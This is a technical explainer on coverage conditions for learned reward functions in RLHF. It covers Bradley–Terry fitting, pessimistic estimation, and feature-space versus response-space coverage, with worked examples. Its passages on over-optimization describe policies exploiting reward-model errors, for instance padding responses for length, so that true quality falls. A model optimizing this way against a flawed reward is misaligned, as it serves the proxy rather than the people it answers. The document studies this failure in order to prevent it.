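# Coverage in feature space and in response space for learned reward functions

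## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the need for coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for fitting a language model to people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to score any response, and an optimizer then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. The shifted model writes responses unlike the ones people compared, so its quality depends on scores that nobody has checked. Coverage is how well the compared responses represent those the reward model will later have to score. Theorists measure it by comparing either the probabilities of individual responses or directions in a space of features, which are measurable properties that different responses share. The first measure is much more demanding, and it applies whenever one assumes nothing about the reward.

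### From comparisons to a policy

A prompt x is the text a user gives the model, and a response y is the full text the model returns. A policy π, here a language model, assigns each response a probability π(y|x) given the prompt. Language models generate text in tokens (words or pieces of words), but the theory usually treats the complete response as one choice. Training starts from a reference policy π₀, typically a model already tuned on example answers. The responses that people compare often come from π₀ too.

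To turn choices into scores, nearly all of this work uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number, and the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Under this model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine the rewards for a prompt only up to a constant. The model also simplifies by ruling out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human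 Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points to evidence of circularity in human decisions and puts the accuracy of reward models fitted this way at around 70% in practice.

We fit the reward function by maximum likelihood. From the candidate reward functions, we choose the r̂ that maximizes the sum of log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻)) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This sum is the total log-probability that r̂ gives to the choices people made. Usually, r̂ is a language model with a linear layer on top that outputs the score, which is called an explicit reward model.

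The last step looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r̂(x, y) under π − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, measured in nats. The penalty weight β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. As Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, the solution has a closed form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β). Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs this formula backwards. It reads β · log(π/π₀) as an implicit reward and fits the policy straight to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

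### Over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure carefully what happens when a policy is optimized hard against a learned reward. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell. A fall in the true reward while the learned reward keeps rising is called over-optimization.

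Under best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = a/2b, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(a − b·log d). A KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise it, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

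Why should the true score fall, and not merely rise more slowly? Write J for the penalized objective computed with the true reward, π̂ for the policy optimized against r̂, and π for any policy one would like to match. Xiong and colleagues show that J(π) − J(π̂) is at most

(average of r − r̂ under π) + (average of r̂ − r under π̂)

The first term measures how far the reward model r̂ undervalues the good policy's responses. The second measures how far it overvalues the responses of the optimized policy π̂. This error is systematic, because optimizing against r̂ raises the probability of responses that r̂ overrates. Unless the reward has some structure, the comparisons limit such errors only on responses similar to those people compared.

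Noisy labels can also cause error. But Gao and colleagues proved that if the true score were Gaussian and the learned score were the true score plus independent Gaussian noise, the true score would still rise with the learned one. Something else must explain the fall, and errors that grow away from the data are a natural candidate. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports evidence consistent with this. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first. Early in training, the two models gave the policy similar scores. Later, the second gave it lower scores than the first, which the researchers attributed to a lack of data among high-scoring responses.

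### Pessimism

The standard theoretical remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the response with the highest lower bound on its reward instead of the highest estimated reward. A small example, with yes-or-no votes in place of comparisons, shows why. Suppose 400 people voted on response A and 70% approved. Another 1,000 responses have four votes each and a true approval rate of 50%. By chance, about 60 of them will have four approvals out of four. Choosing the highest estimate therefore selects one of these, with an estimated approval of 100% and a true approval of 50%, instead of response A.

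We can put an interval around every estimate, wide enough that all 1,001 intervals contain the true values at once with 95% probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a margin of about 0.12 for A and 1.15 for the rest, which is wider than the whole scale. The lower bounds are 0.58 for A and 0 for everything else, so the pessimistic choice, the option with the highest lower bound, is A. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the general result that a pessimistic choice falls short of any given alternative by at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates that alternative, even if the estimates for other options are far off.

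The analogous method for a reward model keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and judges each policy by its lowest value under any of them. This is hard to compute for a language model. The KL penalty is easier to compute, and whether it is an adequate substitute depends on the ratios below.

### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Let μ(y|x) be the probability with which response y enters the comparison data. Response-space coverage of a policy π is the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of

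π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

with 0/0 counted as 0, and a positive number over 0 counted as infinite. Call this largest ratio C. It is a coverage coefficient, because the mean squared error of the reward under π is at most C times the mean squared error under μ. The proof takes one line: each response's squared error enters the first average with weight π and the second with weight μ, and π is never more than C·μ. If C is 100, a typical error of 0.1 on the data can become a typical error of 1 under the policy. Nor is the bound slack when the reward may be any function at all. Put the entire error on the response with the largest ratio, and the squared error grows by exactly C.

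How strong a condition this is depends on which policies have to satisfy it. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, start from the strongest version, global coverage, where one constant bounds the ratio for every policy. They proved that DPO needs it. Take three responses, and a reference policy that gives the first two probability ½ each and the third 0. Suppose the best policy is (0.70, 0.30, 0). Comparisons drawn from the reference policy never include the third response, so DPO could just as well return (0.69, 0.29, 0.02). Its implicit rewards for the first two responses are off by less than 0.04β, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. (A real language model gives almost nothing a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty would be very large and not infinite.)

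RLHF with an explicit reward model escapes this case because it draws fresh responses from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to them. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the optimized policy ends within 2R/β nats of the reference policy, so the data only need to cover the policies inside that KL ball. This intermediate condition is less helpful than it sounds. A policy only 10 nats away can place a tenth of its probability on a response that it makes about exp(100) times as likely as the reference policy does, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio and does little to limit its maximum. For this reason, Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty cannot replace pessimism.

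The weakest condition is that the data cover one target policy, the one whose value the learned policy is guaranteed to match. This is enough with pessimism. Without pessimism, the data must also cover the learned policy, which isn't known in advance. Jiang and Xie add that, with pessimism, if the data miss the best policy, the guarantee still holds against any lesser policy that the data do cover. Recent work, such as *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), targets the best policy under the KL penalty. When the data come from π₀, the closed form above keeps that policy's ratio to π₀ below exp(range of the reward/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 22,000 when β = 0.1 and exp(100) when β = 0.01.

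### Why text makes the demand severe

A counting argument shows that global coverage is infeasible for text. For any response, there is a policy that always produces it, so every response must have a probability of at least 1/C in the data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, so C must be at least that large.

Covering a single policy runs into multiplication. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small preferences compound. If the target policy makes each successive token of some response slightly more likely than the data distribution did, the ratio for the whole response is:

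| Ratio per token | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 20 | 145 |
| 1.05 | 130 | 2.3 million | 4 × 10^10 |
| 1.10 | 14,000 | 2.6 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^20 |

An early training run produced numbers this large. Ye and colleagues reported an average ratio above exp(25), or 7 × 10^10, based on a plot of training curves in Anthropic's 2022 paper. The plot's axis is the square root of the KL divergence, so they presumably exponentiated a KL of 25. That makes the figure a typical ratio, and the largest must be at least as big. A per-token ratio of 1.09 over 300 tokens would produce it. The penalty weight in that run was 0.001, so even a KL of 100 lowered the reward by only 0.1, and Anthropic's researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The divergence can be even larger when the data come from another model. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL of 456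 between two sizes of Google's Gemma model when they considered using the larger to collect data for the smaller.

The run is old, but the distances that models move from their starting points in training have not obviously shrunk since. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops the KL term on the grounds that the model moves far from its starting point anyway. However, its reward comes from checking final answers by rule, so it does not depend on the coverage of comparison data.

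With exp(25) in the error bound, a typical error of 0.1 on the data could grow to 27,000 under the policy, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases in which any method limited to comparisons from the initial policy needs a number of them proportional to a coverage coefficient, which grows exponentially with the distance to the target. Collecting new comparisons from each updated policy improves coverage every round, and in the paper's analysis the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

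### A table of independent responses

All these results allow for the worst case, in which the reward is a table with one row per response and the rows are unrelated. Comparing rows 17 and 18 then gives no information about row 19. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization can achieve in such a table when the rewards are independent Gaussian draws. The expected reward of a response that appears in no comparison stays at its prior mean, so only compared responses can contribute to the gain. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain is at most proportional to the square root of the smaller of K and roughly log M. For 300,000 comparisons, the bound stops rising at about 13 nats, and doubling the bound's maximum would take 300,000⁴ comparisons.

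The shape of this law closely matched experiments with neural reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (R² of 97% to 99%). This is some evidence that the table describes real reward models well, but it isn't conclusive, because structure shared between responses could improve the constants without changing the shape of the curve.

There are also signs that responses share structure. Nearly all the comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 work involved responses from a model with 52 billion parameters. Models more than fifty times smaller, whose responses looked quite different, still improved when trained against the resulting reward model, though less stably. In a purely tabular model, where each response has its own independent value, that improvement would be luck. When Song and colleagues simulated a tabular model, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

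Suppose instead that a response's reward is a weighted sum of two of its properties. Comparisons that vary both properties would then determine the two weights, which could be used to score every response, including those with zero probability in the data. The scores could be correct even if the ratio π/μ were infinite. The data would only have to cover the two feature directions, and this requirement does not depend on the number of possible responses.

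## Coverage in feature space when the reward is linear

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They worked out which weights comparisons can determine and how to choose a policy when some weights remain uncertain. Their reward is

r(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y)

The feature map φ turns a prompt and a response into a vector of d numbers, θ* is the vector of d true weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Only θ* is unknown. For a language model, φ can be the last hidden representation, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B. This representation usually changes while the reward model trains, but the theory treats it as fixed. The theory also assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward is linear in φ. *Offline Constrained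 RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that fitting a linear layer on top of a frozen network does not establish realizability.

### What comparisons reveal about the weights

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on θ*·z, where z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) is the feature difference. A comparison therefore carries information about the weights only along the direction z. The feature-difference covariance Σ summarizes all n comparisons:

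Σ = average of z zᵀ over the comparisons

Σ is a d × d matrix. For any direction u, uᵀΣu is the average of (u·z)², which measures how much the compared responses differ along u. If it is zero, the two responses in every compared pair are the same along u, and more comparisons of the same kind will not reveal the reward's weight in that direction.

Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate and e = θ̂ − θ* its error. Zhu and colleagues measure the error by its Σ-norm, √(eᵀΣe), which is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward differences on the compared pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

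√(eᵀΣe) ≤ c · κ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

Here c is a fixed constant and κ depends on the size of the rewards. (The full statement adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ so that it always has an inverse, and adds a matching term to the bound.)

The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in its slope. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the choices people made. Its curvature along any direction u is at least uᵀΣu/κ, so the loss rises quickly as θ moves away from θ* in directions where the data vary a lot. Label noise makes the slope at θ* nonzero. After rescaling so that Σ is the identity, each of the d directions contributes at most about 1/n to the squared slope, so the slope is at most about √(d/n). Since the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*, the curvature term cannot exceed the slope term, and the bound follows.

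The factor κ equals 2 + exp(D) + exp(−D), where D is the largest possible difference between two rewards, so it is about 22 for D = 3 and 405 for D = 6. When one response nearly always wins, another win is little evidence of whether its reward is higher by 4 or by 6. In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) reduce the effect of κ by weighting each comparison in the covariance by p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the first response wins. A comparison at even odds gets a weight of 0.25, and one at 95% gets about 0.05. In the worst case, their bound still grows with the square root of κ.

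Even when both responses are equally likely to be preferred, the error on the compared pairs is about 2√(d/n) for large n. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, that is 0.4, enough to turn a true 50% preference into a predicted 60%. A smaller effective dimension would reduce this error, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a low-dimensional surface.

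Rankings fit the same scheme. A ranking of four responses gives six feature differences, which span at most three dimensions. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs still gives a convergent estimate, but fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more precise when n is large.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

A small error on the compared pairs does not imply small errors elsewhere. Write m(π) for the average feature vector of policy π's responses, so that its true value is θ*·m(π). The pessimistic estimator of Zhu and colleagues has four steps:

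1. Compute the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ and the covariance Σ.
2. Keep every θ whose distance from θ̂ in the Σ-norm is at most f, where f is the right-hand side of the error bound. These weights form an ellipsoid, short in directions that vary a lot in the data and long in the others. It contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Give each policy the lowest value that any θ in the ellipsoid assigns to it, which is θ̂·m(π) − f · √(m(π)ᵀΣ⁻¹m(π)).
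4. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The formula in step 3 comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. For any error e and feature vector m,

|e·m| = |(Σ^½ e)·(Σ^−½ m)| ≤ √(eᵀΣe) · √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

For weights in the ellipsoid, the first square root is at most f, so the value of π can be lower than θ̂·m(π) by at most f times the second square root. It is lower by exactly that amount when the error in the weights points along −Σ⁻¹m(π) and reaches the boundary of the ellipsoid.

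The guarantee then follows from the general result of Jiang and Xie. If the ellipsoid contains θ*, the policy π̂ that the algorithm returns falls short of any target policy π by at most the amount by which π's lowest value underestimates its true value. This amount is at most 2f · √(m(π)ᵀΣ⁻¹m(π)), since θ̂ may undervalue π by one f-sized margin and the penalty subtracts another. Written out, the bound is

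2c · κ · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · √(m(π)ᵀΣ⁻¹m(π))

The factor of 2 comes from the two margins, κ accounts for the extra error from lopsided preferences, and √((d + log(1/δ))/n) is the statistical error of fitting d weights to n comparisons. The last factor, the coverage coefficient in feature space, is the largest factor by which an error on the compared pairs can grow when we carry it over to the average response of π. For scale, the average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over the compared pairs is always d, so a typical compared pair has a coefficient of about √d.

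The learned policy π̂ does not appear in the bound because pessimism removes the error on that policy's responses. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this error "spurious correlation" in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. The error on the best policy's responses, which they call "intrinsic uncertainty", remains for every method. Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding lower bound for comparisons. If n is large enough, any method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with a coverage coefficient of at most Λ.

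The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features, d, and to the square of the coverage coefficient. Increasing the number of features from 5 to 50 requires ten times as many comparisons, as does increasing the coefficient from 1 to just over 3. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from similar bounds for multi-step problems that coverage, rather than model complexity, is usually the binding constraint.

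### A best response that nobody compared

Zhu and colleagues constructed a case in which the plain estimate fails and the pessimistic one succeeds. The case has one prompt with four possible responses, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | θ̂₁ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
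| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | θ̂₂ |

The third feature is always zero and is included only because the theory requires the weights to sum to zero. The data contain n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂, one comparison of a₂ with a₃, and none involving the best response, a₄.

The single comparison is the only evidence about the first weight. Since the reward of a₂ is 1 below that of a₃, a₂ wins it with a probability of 27%. Maximum likelihood then makes θ̂₁ positive, so a₁ scores higher than a₄, and a₂ scores higher than a₃. A policy that picks the highest learned reward must choose a₁ or a₂ and lose at least 1. Extra comparisons of a₁ with a₂ don't help, because the two differ only in the second feature. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.26 for every n above 1, which is well over the 0.1 in the theorem. (The theory also caps the length of θ, which can undo this if a₁ wins nearly all its comparisons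 with a₂, but the probability of that is never more than about 2%.)

The pessimistic algorithm scores each response by its lowest value over the ellipsoid. When the ellipsoid contains the true weights, this score is at most the true reward, so a₁ gets at most −0.9 and a₂ at most −1. Response a₃ has no features, so its score is exactly 0 and the algorithm always prefers it to both. The coverage coefficient of a₂ is √n, which cancels the 1/√n in f, so the penalty on a₂ never shrinks. The coefficient of a₄ is √(n/(n − 1)), which is almost exactly 1, so its penalty does shrink. The algorithm starts with a₃, at a loss of 0.1, and switches to a₄ once enough comparisons of a₁ with a₂ show that the second weight is positive. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The plain estimate converged in the Σ-norm but kept producing bad policies,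 while the loss of the pessimistic policy shrank towards zero.

Choosing better comparisons would also have solved the problem. Zhu and colleagues propose that the next comparison use the pair whose difference z has the largest zᵀΣ⁻¹z. In the example, this value is about n + 1 for the pairs (a₁, a₃) and (a₂, a₄), and about 1 for (a₁, a₂). The rule would therefore select one of the first two pairs next, and either would provide new evidence about the first weight.

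### The reference vector

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, and the coverage coefficient has to allow for this. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, a₀ with features (1, 1) and a₁ with features (1, 0). The difference between the features is (0, 1), so Σ has a 1 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. Because the first feature is the same for both responses, comparisons can't determine its weight, and the coverage coefficient of a₀ is infinite. (If we add λ times the identity to Σ, the coefficient is about 1/√λ, which grows without limit as λ goes to 0.) But choosing between the two responses requires only the second feature's weight, which the comparisons determine well.

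The solution is to subtract a fixed reference vector v from every feature vector. This lowers every policy's value by the same amount, θ*·v, so it does not change which policy is best. With v = (1, 0), the vector for a₀ becomes (0, 1) and its coefficient becomes 1. In the algorithm and its guarantee, m(π) then stands for the average feature vector minus v.

Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. Another natural choice is the average feature vector of the reference policy. With this choice, pessimism uses a lower bound on a policy's improvement over the reference policy, and any feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its difficulty, cancels. Such features don't cancel when the requirement is on absolute reward. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* considers policies whose average reward must stay above a threshold,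 and notes that adding a prompt-dependent constant to the reward can change whether a policy passes without changing any preference. These constants would not affect a required improvement over a baseline policy.

### From probability ratios to feature directions

Coverage in response space implies coverage in feature space. Suppose both responses in each comparison come independently from the data distribution μ, and that π(y|x)/μ(y|x) never exceeds C. If we draw the first response of each pair from π instead, the probability of any pair rises by a factor of at most C. So for every direction u, the average of (u·z)² rises to at most C · uᵀΣu. With μ's average feature vector as the reference vector v, m is the average of z over these new pairs, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares:

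(u·m)² ≤ C · uᵀΣu

Choosing u = Σ⁻¹m gives mᵀΣ⁻¹m ≤ C. The coverage coefficient in feature space is therefore at most √C.

The converse fails, as the four-response example showed. A policy that always returns a₄ has an infinite probability ratio because a₄ never appears in the data, but its coefficient in feature space is almost exactly 1.

Reinforcement learning theory has a standard measure for this weaker kind of coverage, the relative condition number. Zhou (2023), in *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration*, defines it as the largest value, over all directions u, of

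(average of (u·φ)² under π) / (average of (u·φ)² under μ)

The relative condition number compares how far the features of π and of the data extend in the direction least favorable to the data. For comparisons, we replace φ with the feature difference z in the denominator and with φ − v in the numerator. In the four-response example with v = 0, the relative condition number is n/(n − 1) for the policy that always returns a₄. Zhou notes that it never exceeds the largest probability ratio, and *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) calls a bound on it a much weaker assumption than a bound on the ratio. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, in linear multi-step problems with pessimism, a finite value for a single target policy is enough for learning.

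Global coverage also becomes feasible in feature space, where it only requires Σ to have no zero eigenvalue, instead of a positive probability for each of some 10^470 strings as in response space. A set of d comparisons can meet this requirement if their feature differences are linearly independent. For Llama 3 8B, that is 4,096 comparisons, although precise estimates require many more.

The two measures of coverage can differ greatly for an optimized policy, even in a simple model. Suppose that for each prompt, the features of the reference policy's responses are Gaussian with covariance V, and that people compare pairs of these responses, so that Σ = 2V. Optimizing a linear reward with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(θ̂·φ/β). For a Gaussian, this shifts the mean by m = Vθ̂/β and leaves the covariance unchanged. The KL divergence from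 the reference policy is then ½mᵀV⁻¹m, which equals mᵀΣ⁻¹m, so the coverage coefficient in feature space is the square root of the KL divergence. At a KL divergence of 25 nats, the coefficient is 5, while a typical ratio of a response's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the reference policy is exp(25), or about 7 × 10^10.

The same model cannot reproduce the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed, in which the true reward rose and then fell. In the model, the policy's average features move in a straight line as the penalty weight falls, so the true reward changes in proportion to the learned one and cannot switch from rising to falling. In their experiments, therefore, either the features were not Gaussian or the rewards were not linear in a fixed set of features.

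### Average responses and individual responses

The coefficient uses the target policy's average feature vector, and averaging can hide large errors in individual scores. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, a legal question and a casual chat, and two features, content quality and formality. The responses in each compared pair differ a lot in quality but little in formality, so Σ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Relative to the reference vector, the target policy's responses have features (1, 5) on the legal question and (1, −5) in the chat.

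The average feature vector is (1, 0), with a coefficient of 1. The individual responses each have a coefficient of √(1 + 25/0.01), or about 50. If the estimated weight of formality is too high by 0.2, the reward model overrates the legal answer by 1 and underrates the chat reply by 1, but the policy's estimated average reward is still correct.

Many analyses use the average of the individual coefficients, which is 50 here. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a looser alternative, because it requires coverage of the policy's responses one by one. The average of the squared coefficients equals the squared coefficient of the average feature vector plus a term for the variance of the features, here 2,501 = 1 + 2,500. *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues,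 2023) identifies this variance term as the difference between the usual coverage ratio and the one based on the average feature vector.

The coefficient of the average is enough to guarantee the policy's average value, but it guarantees nothing about the answer to any one prompt. Flagging unreliable scores requires the individual coefficients. An algorithm that penalizes the average, as Zhu and colleagues do, must choose the responses to all prompts together, because errors on different prompts may cancel, whereas one that penalizes individual coefficients can choose separately for each prompt but is more cautious than the average value requires.

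The dependence on d can also disappear if we only want to estimate the value of one policy, fixed before we see the data, because only the error along a single direction m then matters. For data with observed scores instead of comparisons, Amortila and colleagues give an error bound proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n) times the coverage coefficient, without the factor √d. That factor returns when we use the data to choose among policies, because the bound must then hold in every direction at once. With 4,096 features, the difference is a factor of up to 64.

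### Two correlated features

Correlated features are a common cause of poor coverage. Suppose the features are content quality and length, scaled so that the differences between compared responses have mean zero and variance 1 in each. If these differences have a correlation of 0.9, the longer response also has the better content in most pairs. Σ then has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, and its eigenvalues are 1.9 for the direction "longer and better" and 0.1 for "longer but worse".

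The precision of an estimated weight depends on n times the eigenvalue. At even odds, the standard error of the weight along an eigenvector is about 2/√(n · eigenvalue). With 10,000 comparisons:

| Correlation | Eigenvalue, longer and better | Eigenvalue, longer but worse | Standard error, longer and better | Standard error, longer but worse | Data needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
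| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 19 times |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.20 | 199 times |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.63 | 1,999 times |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.014 | infinite | no amount suffices |

At a correlation of 1, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) predict the same preference for every compared pair. But padding a response by one unit of length without changing its content raises its reward by 0, 1 or 2, respectively. If padding annoys readers, the true weights might be (3, −1), which fit the data equally well.

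If the differences are Gaussian and their correlation is below 1, every combination of quality and length can occur in the data, but some are so rare that the estimate is poor. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes more generally that small eigenvalues can leave the guarantees weak even if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

A few well-chosen comparisons greatly improve coverage. If we replace 5% of the pairs with ones in which one response is one unit longer and one unit worse than the other, the small eigenvalue rises from 0.1 to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195. In that eigenvalue's direction, this is almost as good as doubling the dataset. The selection rule of Zhu and colleagues would choose such pairs because their zᵀΣ⁻¹z is 20, compared with about 1 for a pair in which one response is one unit longer and one unit better.

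Whether the weak direction harms the final policy depends on the optimizer. With no penalty, a small overestimate of the weight of length can lead to very long responses. A KL penalty discourages this when the comparisons come from the reference policy, because moving the policy in a direction that varies little in the data incurs a larger KL penalty. In the Gaussian model above, with comparisons at close to even odds, this larger penalty exactly cancels the effect of the larger estimation error in the weak direction. The expected loss in the penalized objective is d/(β·n), whatever the correlation. For two features, β = 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons, it is 0.002.

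This helps explain a result that seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty and sufficient coverage, optimizing against the plain estimate works without pessimism, and that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The four-response example has no KL penalty, and d/(β·n) grows without limit as β goes to 0. The cancellation also depends on the comparisons coming from the reference policy. If they come from another model, moving the policy in a direction can incur little KL penalty even when that direction is poorly measured.

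Pessimism can be applied without constructing an ellipsoid. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes value-incentivized preference optimization, which adds a term to the fitting loss that favors reward functions under which even the best policy does poorly. With linear rewards and sufficient coverage, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks at the standard rate of 1/√n. Unlike the ellipsoid, this method is practical for a neural network.

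### Coverage over several steps

In a dialogue or a task with several stages, each action changes the situations that follow, so the data must cover the features at later steps as well as the initial ones. Amortila and colleagues study this case assuming that the expected discounted sum of future rewards is linear in the features, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by g^t for some g below 1. They fit the matrix B that best predicts the next step's features under the target policy from the current ones. They then add up the discounted features predicted for all steps, starting from the policy's average initial features φ₀, to get (1 − g)(φ₀ + gBφ₀ + g²B²φ₀ + …). They call the squared Σ⁻¹-norm of this sum the feature-dynamics coverage, where Σ is now the average of φφᵀ in the data. With g = 0, it reduces to the squared one-step coefficient. With a single feature and g = 0.9, it equals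 that squared coefficient if B = 1 and is 100 times as large if B = 1.1, and the sum diverges once B reaches 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The sum can diverge even though the real features stay bounded, because B is only the best linear prediction. If the true dynamics of the features are exactly linear, the sum equals the discounted average of the features that the policy visits, and the data only have to cover that average.

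## Scoring responses that the data never contained

In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, comparisons of a₁ with a₂ revealed the value of a₄, even though a₄ appeared in no comparison. Sports statisticians have long relied on the same effect. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the original Bradley–Terry model can't do this, because it gives every competitor a separate strength and so has no estimate for a team that hasn't played yet. Separate strengths are fine for a chatbot leaderboard on which 130 language models have played an average of more than 26,000 matches each. In reward modeling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses provide only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate strengths takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

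In 1973, Springall assumed that a competitor's strength is a weighted sum of known characteristics, such as a team's composition or funding. Logistic regression on the differences between competitors' characteristics estimates the weights, so a newcomer's strength can be calculated from its characteristics before its first match. For a response, the characteristics are the entries of the feature vector φ(x, y). But a fitted model returns a score for any response, whether or not the data support that score.

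### When the data determine an unseen score

Suppose we had unlimited comparisons, so we knew the exact preference probability for every pair in the data. For comparisons, two reward functions agree if they give the same differences in reward. The data then determine the score of a new response if all functions in the class that agree on the data also agree on the new response. If some of them disagree on it, more data of the same kind can't tell us which is right.

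Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) state the condition generally, for predicting an outcome from observed inputs, in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. Any two functions in the class that are equal on the support of the training data (roughly, the inputs that can occur in it) must be equal everywhere. If the data also determine the true function on the support, and the test inputs arise in a suitably restricted way, accurate prediction is possible however far the test distribution is from the training distribution.

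Whether the condition holds depends on the function class as much as on the data. Christiansen and colleagues prove that it fails for the class of all continuous functions. For any prediction rule, some true function is consistent with the training data and makes the rule's worst-case error exceed the best achievable error by an arbitrarily large amount. The condition fails for the same reason when the class is a table that scores each response independently.

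For linear rewards, the condition reduces to linear algebra. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the feature differences of the compared pairs, and let z be the difference between the new response and a response to the same prompt that we want to rank it against. Two weight vectors θ and θ′ agree on the data if (θ − θ′)·zᵢ = 0 for every i. There are two cases:

- If z is a combination c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ, then (θ − θ′)·z = 0 too. The new reward difference is the same combination of reward differences that we already know.
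- If it is not, then z has a component u at right angles to every zᵢ. Adding a multiple of u to the weights changes no prediction on the data, but it can change the new reward difference by any amount.

The data therefore determine the new reward difference exactly when z lies in the span of the compared differences.

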